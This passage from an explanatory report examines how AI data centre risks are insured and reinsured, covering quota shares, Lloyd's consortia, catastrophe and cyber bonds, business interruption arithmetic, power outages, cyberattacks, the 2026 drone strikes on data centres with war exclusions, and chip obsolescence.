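| MS Amlin's consortium | $17.5 million of extra capacity per contract | launched in May 2026 | four Lloyd's syndicates, including one backed by pension funds |
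| Fidelis's construction consortium | $250 million at first | launched before January 2026 | Fidelis companies and new capital, with a Blackstone-backed syndicate due to join |

Zurich's deal provides up to $1 billion of capacity for its worldwide data centre construction business. It was one of three new quota shares that Zurich arranged in 2026, and the other two cover onshore energy and corporate liability (Jain, 2026, *Zurich gets $1bn reinsurance protection for data centres*). The announcement omitted the percentage, so readers cannot tell how much cover Zurich could now offer on one project. A 50% share would support up to $2 billion of cover, while a 20% share would support up to $5 billion.

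Construction was probably an easier place to start than finished data centres, because construction policies often exclude the chips, which investors find hard to value.

According to Artemis, Zurich obtained part of a separate reinsurance contract from outside investors who put up collateral. That contract begins to pay when Zurich's yearly catastrophe losses reach $850 million. Zurich did not mention such investors for the data centre deal. In September, Intelligent Insurer's *Zurich targets data centres with $1bn deal; mulls first sidecar* (2026) distinguished the deal from a sidecar that Zurich was only considering. Both details suggest that the $1 billion came from ordinary reinsurers.

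Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026) reported in June that investment in data centres might soon require insurers to spread the risk by selling securitisation products to investors.

Aon's deal is a treaty, a reinsurance contract that covers a whole class of policies so that the insurer does not have to negotiate protection for each one. Aon's Greg Case said it "aligns up to $5 billion of capital through the insurance value chain" behind one leading insurer, according to Artemis' *Global data center expansion presents clear role for ILS and capital markets*. Case did not name the insurer or say how the treaty divides losses. The $5 billion may therefore include the insurer's own share, so it is not necessarily all new money from reinsurers.

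Outside investors support MS Amlin's consortium, a group of Lloyd's syndicates that follow its decisions. A syndicate is a pool of capital that accepts insurance risks in the Lloyd's market. The consortium raised MS Amlin's maximum commitment to a single property reinsurance contract from $50 million to $67.5 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). MS Amlin selects the risks and handles the claims, so the other members have to trust its judgement, much as sidecar investors trust an insurer's. Araullo, in *MS Amlin boosts property treaty line size 35% with four Lloyd's syndicates*, reports that the reinsurance broker Howden Re describes such consortia as a long-standing form of "follow capacity".

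Two of the four syndicates belong to Nephila, an investment manager that specialises in insurance risk. Lloyd's (2021) announced that investors including four pension funds had provided the capital for one, Syndicate 2358. The other, Syndicate 2359, specialises in catastrophe reinsurance, according to Singh (2025).

Some pension money may therefore already support data centre insurance, but the amount is small. The four syndicates together add $17.5 million per contract, less than 0.1% of the value of a $20 billion campus. MS Amlin also uses the consortium for other kinds of property.

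The Fidelis Partnership's consortium is larger and specifically covers the construction of AI data centres. It concentrates on the upper layers of insurance towers, where cover has not kept up with demand. Global Reinsurance's *New facility at the Lloyd’s market offers $250m capacity* reported that, from January 2026, a syndicate backed by Blackstone would add to the initial $250 million.

Other investors may have taken on data centre risk through deals that weren't advertised as covering data centres. Artemis reported in September that Swiss Re already shares portfolios of natural catastrophe risk with outside partners through sidecars. Gianfranco Lot indicated that these sidecars would include data centres too. Artemis also says some insurance-linked arrangements for data centres are already in use. Zurich's and Aon's reinsurers could also have passed part of their share of the risk to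 investors without announcing it.

### What fund managers prefer

Fund managers disagree about whether to back data centres alone or as part of a wider business. Euler wants a dedicated fund, but other managers have discussed with insurers whether to include data centres in a broader quota share, Insurance Insider ILS reported.

A broad quota share would partly answer Dinesh Pawar's complaint that a fund might do a lot of work for one small investment. If data centres made up 5% of an insurer's property business, investors could rely on its record with the other 95%. The insurer might like this less, because getting help with data centres would mean giving up part of its profit on offices and factories that it could comfortably insure alone.

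A dedicated sidecar would help the insurer where it most needs help, let investors choose the risk deliberately, and show more clearly how much they had at stake. Lot said in September that insurers were setting up separate vehicles and treaties for data centres, and welcomed the trend because it helps reinsurers see where the sites are and how much risk has accumulated.

Which losses investors should share is equally unsettled. Aon sees a role for outside investors mainly in the upper layers of cover. A catastrophe bond or a private contract for one layer would suit that role better than a quota share. The London panel in September, which included Hilti, also thought that insurance-linked investors could cover the most severe losses. It suggested that these investors might start by protecting insurers and reinsurers, because those companies already hold risk from many sites.

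Some managers prefer to combine the structures. Cahal Doris, who runs private insurance-linked investments at Twelve Securis, argued in August that investors should add private deals to their catastrophe bonds, because the public market excludes a large part of the available risk. A fund holding both could sell bonds if clients wanted their money back, while the rest of its investments stayed in sidecars or private contracts. Doris was speaking about the market in general, and he manages the kind of private deals he recommends.

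Jason Bolding, the chief executive of Gallagher Securities, applied the same idea to data centres. He thinks filling the gap will take a combination of ordinary insurance and reinsurance, captives, catastrophe bonds and sidecars.

The insurer in the earlier example could use both contracts. A 20% quota share would pay $1 billion of a $5 billion natural disaster loss, leaving $4 billion. A bond covering the insurer's remaining losses between $3 billion and $4 billion would pay another $1 billion. The insurer would bear $3 billion instead of the $4 billion it would bear with either contract alone, but it would both give up part of its premium and pay a spread.

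## Data centre risks that a natural-disaster bond leaves uncovered

Unlike a quota share of a property policy, a bond for earthquakes and hurricanes would not help pay for an ordinary fire, a power failure or most of the other events that worry lenders.

Besides the lenders' concerns, ProgramBusiness mentioned targeted attacks and weaker long-term demand for computing as risks to data centres. The table sorts the main risks by whether an earthquake or hurricane bond would pay.

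| Risk | Would the bond pay? | Who usually bears the loss now |
|---|---|---|
| Fire from an electrical or battery fault | no | property insurers, up to the policy limit |
| Construction delay | not for the delay itself, unless the terms include it | construction insurers if insured damage caused the delay, otherwise the developer or a contractor |
| Cancelled project | no | the developer and its lenders |
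| Power or water failure away from the site | usually not | the owner, apart from any extension to its policy |
| Cyberattack | no | cyber insurers for part of it, the owner for the rest |
| Military attack | no | the owner, unless it bought war cover |
| Obsolete chips or falling demand | no | the owner, then its lenders |

The lenders' list also included flood and the loss of chips. The bond might pay for both if a hurricane flooded the campus, but it would pay nothing if a cooling pipe burst.

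Insurance Services Office's *Causes of Loss* (2011), a standard form for US property policies, excludes earthquakes and floods, so an owner has to buy that cover separately. Large campuses usually have negotiated policies with different wording, but these contain many of the same exclusions.

### Fire, delay and cancellation

Fire is the easiest of these risks to insure. The threat is growing because operators now put lithium-ion batteries inside server racks, which Swiss Re describes as a new source of ignition. In September 2025 a battery failed during maintenance at a South Korean government data centre, and the resulting fire disrupted 647 public services. The insurer FM now recommends walls that can withstand a fire for two hours instead of one.

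Property insurance normally covers such a fire, so a lender mainly has to check that the policy covers the chips and has a high enough limit. If a tenant owns the chips, it may be unclear who has to insure them. Lockton's *Data Centre Market Update* (2026) warns that responsibility for customers' equipment often falls into a "grey area", and that a major loss could lead to disputes over leases.

Construction delays are harder to insure. Oehninger and Nemeroff write in *Key Insurance Coverage Considerations for AI Data Centers* that builder's risk insurance generally covers physical loss or damage during construction. Delay in start-up insurance also covers the income the owner loses when damage postpones the opening. Buyers often negotiate this cover as an afterthought, according to Bracewell in Law360 (2026).

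If a fire destroys a gas turbine, replacing it could take much longer than repairing the building. Clyde & Co puts the delivery time for new turbines at eight years, which makes a claim for lost income more likely to reach the policy limit.

If the turbine is only late, there is no damage to claim for. Developers can protect themselves against some of these problems with two products unrelated to the weather: surety bonds, in which a third party guarantees a contractor's work, and insurance against a subcontractor's default.

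A project can also fail because a government or a utility changes the terms. *Data Center Legal Risks* (Chen, Viswanathan and Feltman-Frank, 2026) reports that Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on new data centres, which the governor vetoed, and that 11 other states were considering similar laws.

A developer that cancels a data centre may owe its electricity supplier a large fee even if construction has not started, and a natural-disaster bond would not cover it. Under a Kansas electricity tariff for customers that need more than 75 megawatts, a customer that leaves early owes its minimum monthly bill for every remaining month of its contract, or for 12 months if fewer remain. If the minimum bill were $10 million a month and 40 months remained, the developer would owe $400 million.

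### How to calculate lost income

Business interruption insurance is meant to put the owner in the financial position it would have been in without the damage. The usual calculation is:

**Business interruption loss = revenue lost − costs saved + extra costs of limiting the loss**

Insurers count only the time it should take to repair the damage, known as the period of restoration, and usually leave out the first few days.

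Suppose one building on the example campus takes in $100 million a month in revenue. It spends $30 million on electricity and other costs that stop when the building closes, and $45 million on staff, maintenance and loan interest, which continue. The other $25 million is profit. If the building closes, the owner loses $100 million of revenue but saves $30 million of costs, so the loss is $70 million a month, which equals the lost profit plus the continuing expenses.

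A fire then causes $400 million of damage and closes the building for nine months. The lost income comes to $630 million, or about $623 million after a three-day waiting period. This is more than one and a half times the property damage, and a lender would be counting on part of that income to pay the interest on its loan.

Insurers and their customers can disagree about the length of the restoration period. Chen and colleagues describe an Ohio data centre that lost service after an electrical contractor caused a power surge. The data centre and its insurer disputed how long an interruption the policy covered. An appeals court sided with the data centre in 2017, partly because courts interpret ambiguous insurance wording in favour of the customer.

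Some losses continue after the repairs, because customers who moved to a competitor during the outage may never return. Law360 notes that losses from these departures, contractual penalties and reputational damage can last longer than the period a standard policy covers. Owners can buy an extension, but they have to guess in advance how long customers will take to come back.

### Why downtime is hard to value across many sites

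Losses from business interruption are easiest to calculate for a developer that rents a building to one tenant, because the lease states the income that would be lost. S&P Global considers this risk relatively straightforward to insure for property developers but much harder for hyperscalers, whose losses depend on how much computing capacity they use and how their data centres are connected.

Suppose a cloud company has ten identical campuses and one of them closes. If each campus was running at 80% of capacity, the other nine would have spare room equal to 1.8 campuses, more than enough for the displaced work. The company might lose no revenue, although moving the work would cost something. If each campus was running at 95%, the other nine would have room for only 0.45 of a campus, so they could take on only about half of the closed site's work.

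The loss from the same damage could therefore be small in a quiet month and very large in a busy one. An insurer setting the premium a year earlier would need to predict how busy the whole network will be.

The company also chooses which work to drop. It could keep serving paying customers and stop training its own new AI model. Its accounts would then show little lost revenue, but launching the model late might cost it a great deal. There is no lease or invoice from which to value that delay, so the insurer and the company could reasonably reach very different figures.

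Lockton calls penalties for missing a promised level of service a major gap in cover, because traditional property policies do not pay when service fails without physical damage. Some operators are interested in parametric cover that would pay after a defined failure in performance.

### An undamaged data centre without power

A disaster can stop a data centre without damaging it. Insurance Insider ILS raises the possibility of a natural catastrophe hitting an energy substation several miles away.

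Suppose a hurricane destroys the substation that supplies the example campus and the replacement takes six months. The four buildings are intact but cannot operate. The owner loses $70 million a month on each building, or $1.68 billion in total.

The example bond covers damage to the campus between $3 billion and $4 billion, so it would pay nothing. Even if its terms also counted lost income, the outage would have to last nearly 11 months before the bond began to pay. A parametric bond would pay only if the hurricane was strong enough at the campus.

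The owner's ordinary insurance may not help either. The standard US form excludes power and water failures that begin away from the insured premises, including those caused by insufficient capacity or reduced supply. PropertyCasualty360's *Utility Services Direct Damage and Time Element Losses and Coverages* (2020) describes an extension that owners can buy to cover income lost when a utility's equipment is physically damaged. The extension applies only if the policy covers the cause of the damage, so it would not apply if floodwater destroyed a substation and the policy excluded floods.

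Insurance against damage at a supplier's premises may not be an adequate alternative, because it can exclude the suppliers that matter most to a data centre. A policy in the files of the City of Everett, in Washington state, covers income lost because of such damage, starting after 72 hours, but its definition of a supplier's services leaves out water, communications and power.

This kind of cover also often has a sublimit, a cap well below the main policy limit. With a sublimit of $100 million, the owner in the example would still be $1.58 billion short.

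Some power failures involve no physical damage. If the grid operator cuts supply because demand is too high, even the extension would not pay. The law firm Robins Kaplan's *The August 2003 Blackout and Insurance Coverage for Power Outage Losses* explains that the first question in any such claim is whether insured property suffered direct physical loss or damage. Physical damage is also missing when a city restricts water during a drought. Swiss Re notes that a data centre might then have to change its cooling method or shut down temporarily.

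Generating power on site reduces a data centre's dependence on the grid, but the owner of the power plant needs separate equipment breakdown cover because the standard form excludes mechanical breakdown. Swiss Re cites reports that about 30% of planned US data centre capacity could have on-site generation.

Shared substations are another source of accumulation for insurers. In Artemis' *Collateralized ILS, parametrics playing role in digital infrastructure risks*, Jeremy Goodman of Guy Carpenter said that a single transformer failure or grid outage could affect several campuses at once. Goodman said the market was responding with parametric "outage layers" and collateralised insurance-linked securities. A bond that paid for each day without grid power would suit a substation failure much better than a hurricane bond would. But investors would need a model of the grid, whose failures are not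 all caused by weather.

### Whether backup systems keep the loss small

Specialists disagree about how large business interruption losses will be. One modelling source told Insurance Insider ILS that good backup arrangements would limit them. In the same article, Adil Imani of Verisk said they could "compound really quickly" and exceed the damage to the building and contents. Lockton also reports that even minor incidents can cause interruption costs far above the physical damage.

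Both views can be right because they apply to different events. Backup generators work well during a short grid failure, as they did at the Durham data centre in 2011, and they are the main reason most power cuts never become insurance claims. They do not help if a fire destroys the servers or an outage lasts longer than the fuel supply.

The ratio of lost income to property damage also depends on how much the event destroys. In the fire example, lost income exceeds the $400 million of property damage after about six months. If a tornado destroyed the $5 billion building and rebuilding took two years, the owner would lose $1.68 billion of income, about a third of the property damage. Lost income is therefore most likely to exceed property damage when an event breaks something small but essential, such as a transformer or a cooling system.

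Power problems are a poor match for the example bond, which starts to pay only after $3 billion of damage. They account for 45% of data centre outages, according to Uptime Institute survey figures that Swiss Re cites. Most of those outages are probably short, but the survey suggests that lenders have good reason to worry about electricity as well as storms.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack can fall between a property policy and a cyber policy. The consultancy BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* describes a hypothetical attacker who steals a password from a company that maintains the air conditioning, turns down the cooling in one server hall and hides the rising temperature from the staff. The servers overheat and shut down, and customers lose service for about three hours.

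The property policy would probably not pay because nothing was damaged. The operator could claim under a cyber policy, but the three-hour outage would probably fall within the waiting period. Even if the outage had lasted longer, the insurer might have limited the claim because the attack began at an outside supplier.

If a cyber event caused a data centre to overheat and ruined its servers, the property policy might pay little, since such policies tend to limit cover for damage from cyber events. A cyber policy may not cover physical damage adequately either.

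By contrast, a federal court in Kentucky ruled in 2013 that overheating after an air-conditioning failure did count as physical damage, Chen and colleagues report. The heat had altered components of a hospital's data storage system, and the court also counted the loss of the system's very high reliability as damage. An owner could therefore be covered if servers overheat after a mechanical fault, but not if the same servers overheat after a hack.

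### The Cumulus Re and PoleStar Re bonds

The Cumulus Re bond pays Hannover Re if cloud services in certain US regions stop for longer than a set waiting period. The first two bonds in the series required an outage of more than 24 hours. The 2026 bond has a somewhat different waiting period, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026). Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services, decides whether an outage meets the terms.

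Investors paid about $32.6 million for notes with a face value of $35 million, a price of 93%. If no qualifying outage occurs before the notes mature in April 2027, investors gain about $2.4 million, a return of 7.5% in roughly a year.

The bond protects Hannover Re against claims from the cyber insurers it reinsures. Even if a data centre were destroyed and the outage lasted long enough to trigger a payout, Hannover Re would receive the money, and the building's owner would still have to claim elsewhere.

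PoleStar Re 2026-1, sponsored by the insurer Beazley, is much larger. It has an indemnity trigger and runs until the end of 2028. It covers Beazley's losses above a set amount from a single cyber event, such as widespread malware that could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* gives the terms of the bond's three classes of notes.

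| Class | Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Beazley pays about $25 million a year for $300 million of protection, while investors' modelled losses average about $3.7 million a year. Class A has almost the same expected loss as the example data centre bond but pays 7% instead of 2%. At 7%, a $1 billion bond would cost its sponsor $70 million a year.

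In industry interviews for *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, Pain (2024) found that the price is high partly because a cyber incident can affect many companies at once and lower the value of investors' other assets. Pain also found that cyber policies vary in how they word their exclusions for war and failures of critical infrastructure. An attack on the power grid that shut down a data centre might fall within such an exclusion.

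PoleStar Re pays when claims on Beazley's cyber policies are large enough. Like Cumulus Re, it does not insure buildings, so the owner of a hacked data centre benefits only if it has a cyber policy with Beazley, and only up to that policy's limit.

### The attacks of 2026 and war exclusions

Deliberate attack was a largely theoretical risk for commercial data centres until 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Rosanes reported that these were the first known deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres and that more strikes followed in Bahrain and Dubai. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile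 attacks* reported that Amazon expected repairs to take months.

In October, drones hit a site owned by the technology company Yandex in the first major attack on a Russian data centre (Stolyarov and Bryanski, 2026, *Drones Hit Yandex Site in First Major Attack on Russian Data Hub*). Within a week, drones had struck Yandex's data centres three times and then hit Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo, the largest in Russia. Sberbank said its services were working normally, but neither company said whether its supercomputers were damaged (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Ukrainian Drones Hit Russia's Top Data Center in Attack on AI Ambitions*).

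The standard US property insurance form excludes war, including undeclared war, and "warlike action by a military force". It also excludes earthquakes but covers a fire that follows one. It makes no such exception for a fire that follows a military strike. If a drone strike started a small fire that spread, the owner could be left without cover for the whole building.

The exclusion's effect on Amazon is less certain. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* stated that insurance did not cover the damage. It relied on a remark to Forbes by Tom Harper, a data centre specialist at the broker Gallagher, that policies typically exclude war. This is true of ordinary insurance, but it does not establish what cover Amazon had bought. The $150 million was also the reported cost of credits to customers, not repairs.

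Amazon could have bought separate war insurance, which was fairly cheap before the conflict. In *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), Joe Peiser of Aon described how quickly the market changed.

| War and terrorism cover in the Gulf | Before the conflict | Early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of a $100 million policy | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Most cover available for one data centre | $3 billion | about $100 million |

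An owner who waited until April could therefore insure only 0.5% of a $20 billion campus, at 20 times the earlier price. Policies already in force kept their old premiums, so a lender relying on one would need to know when it expired.

Attacks outside a war zone may be harder to classify. The standard exclusion also covers governments that act through "other agents", so an insurer might refuse a claim for a drone attack if it could show that a foreign state had sent the attackers. If activists or criminals carried out the same attack, the owner might be able to claim under a terrorism policy.

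A saboteur could cause large losses with little physical damage. Jerry Smith of the advisory firm Blackthorn said that drones need to hit only "the key components" to take a site offline and sharply raise interruption costs, according to Global Reinsurance. Damage to the outdoor cooling equipment might cost a few million dollars to repair but cause hundreds of millions in lost income.

### Obsolete chips and weak demand

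A data centre can lose most of its value without physical damage. If a competitor's newer chips do the same work for half the price, the owner may have to halve its own prices or lose customers. The standard form excludes wear and tear and "delay, loss of use or loss of market". It also excludes income lost because a tenant cancels a lease, unless the cancellation follows directly from an insured shutdown.

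Insurers have good reasons to exclude falling demand and obsolescence. A fire happens at a known time and place, and an engineer can work out the cost of repairs, but a fall in demand has no clear starting point. It would also hit most data centres at once, so premiums from unaffected owners could not pay for the losses. Owners decide how many chips to buy and when to replace them, so an owner insured against obsolescence could buy too many and leave the insurer to cover the loss.

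Shareholders bear uncovered losses first, followed by lenders if the owner cannot repay its debts. A long lease passes some of the risk to the tenant, and a guarantee from a large technology company passes some to the guarantor.

Weak demand also makes the owner's other insurance less valuable. In the earlier example, the building had revenue of $100 million a month and costs of $75 million. If revenue falls to $50 million and costs stay the same, the owner loses $25 million a month. If a fire then closes the building, the owner loses the remaining $50 million of revenue but saves $30 million of costs, so the insurer pays $20 million a month, compared with $70 million before revenue fell. Staff, maintenance and loan interest still cost the owner $45 million a month.

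An unfinished campus could be worse off. Clyde & Co advises insurers to include "cessation of works" clauses in case a market correction makes projects unviable. Depending on the wording, a developer that stopped building because demand had fallen could lose some of its construction cover while the half-built site stood empty and exposed to storms.
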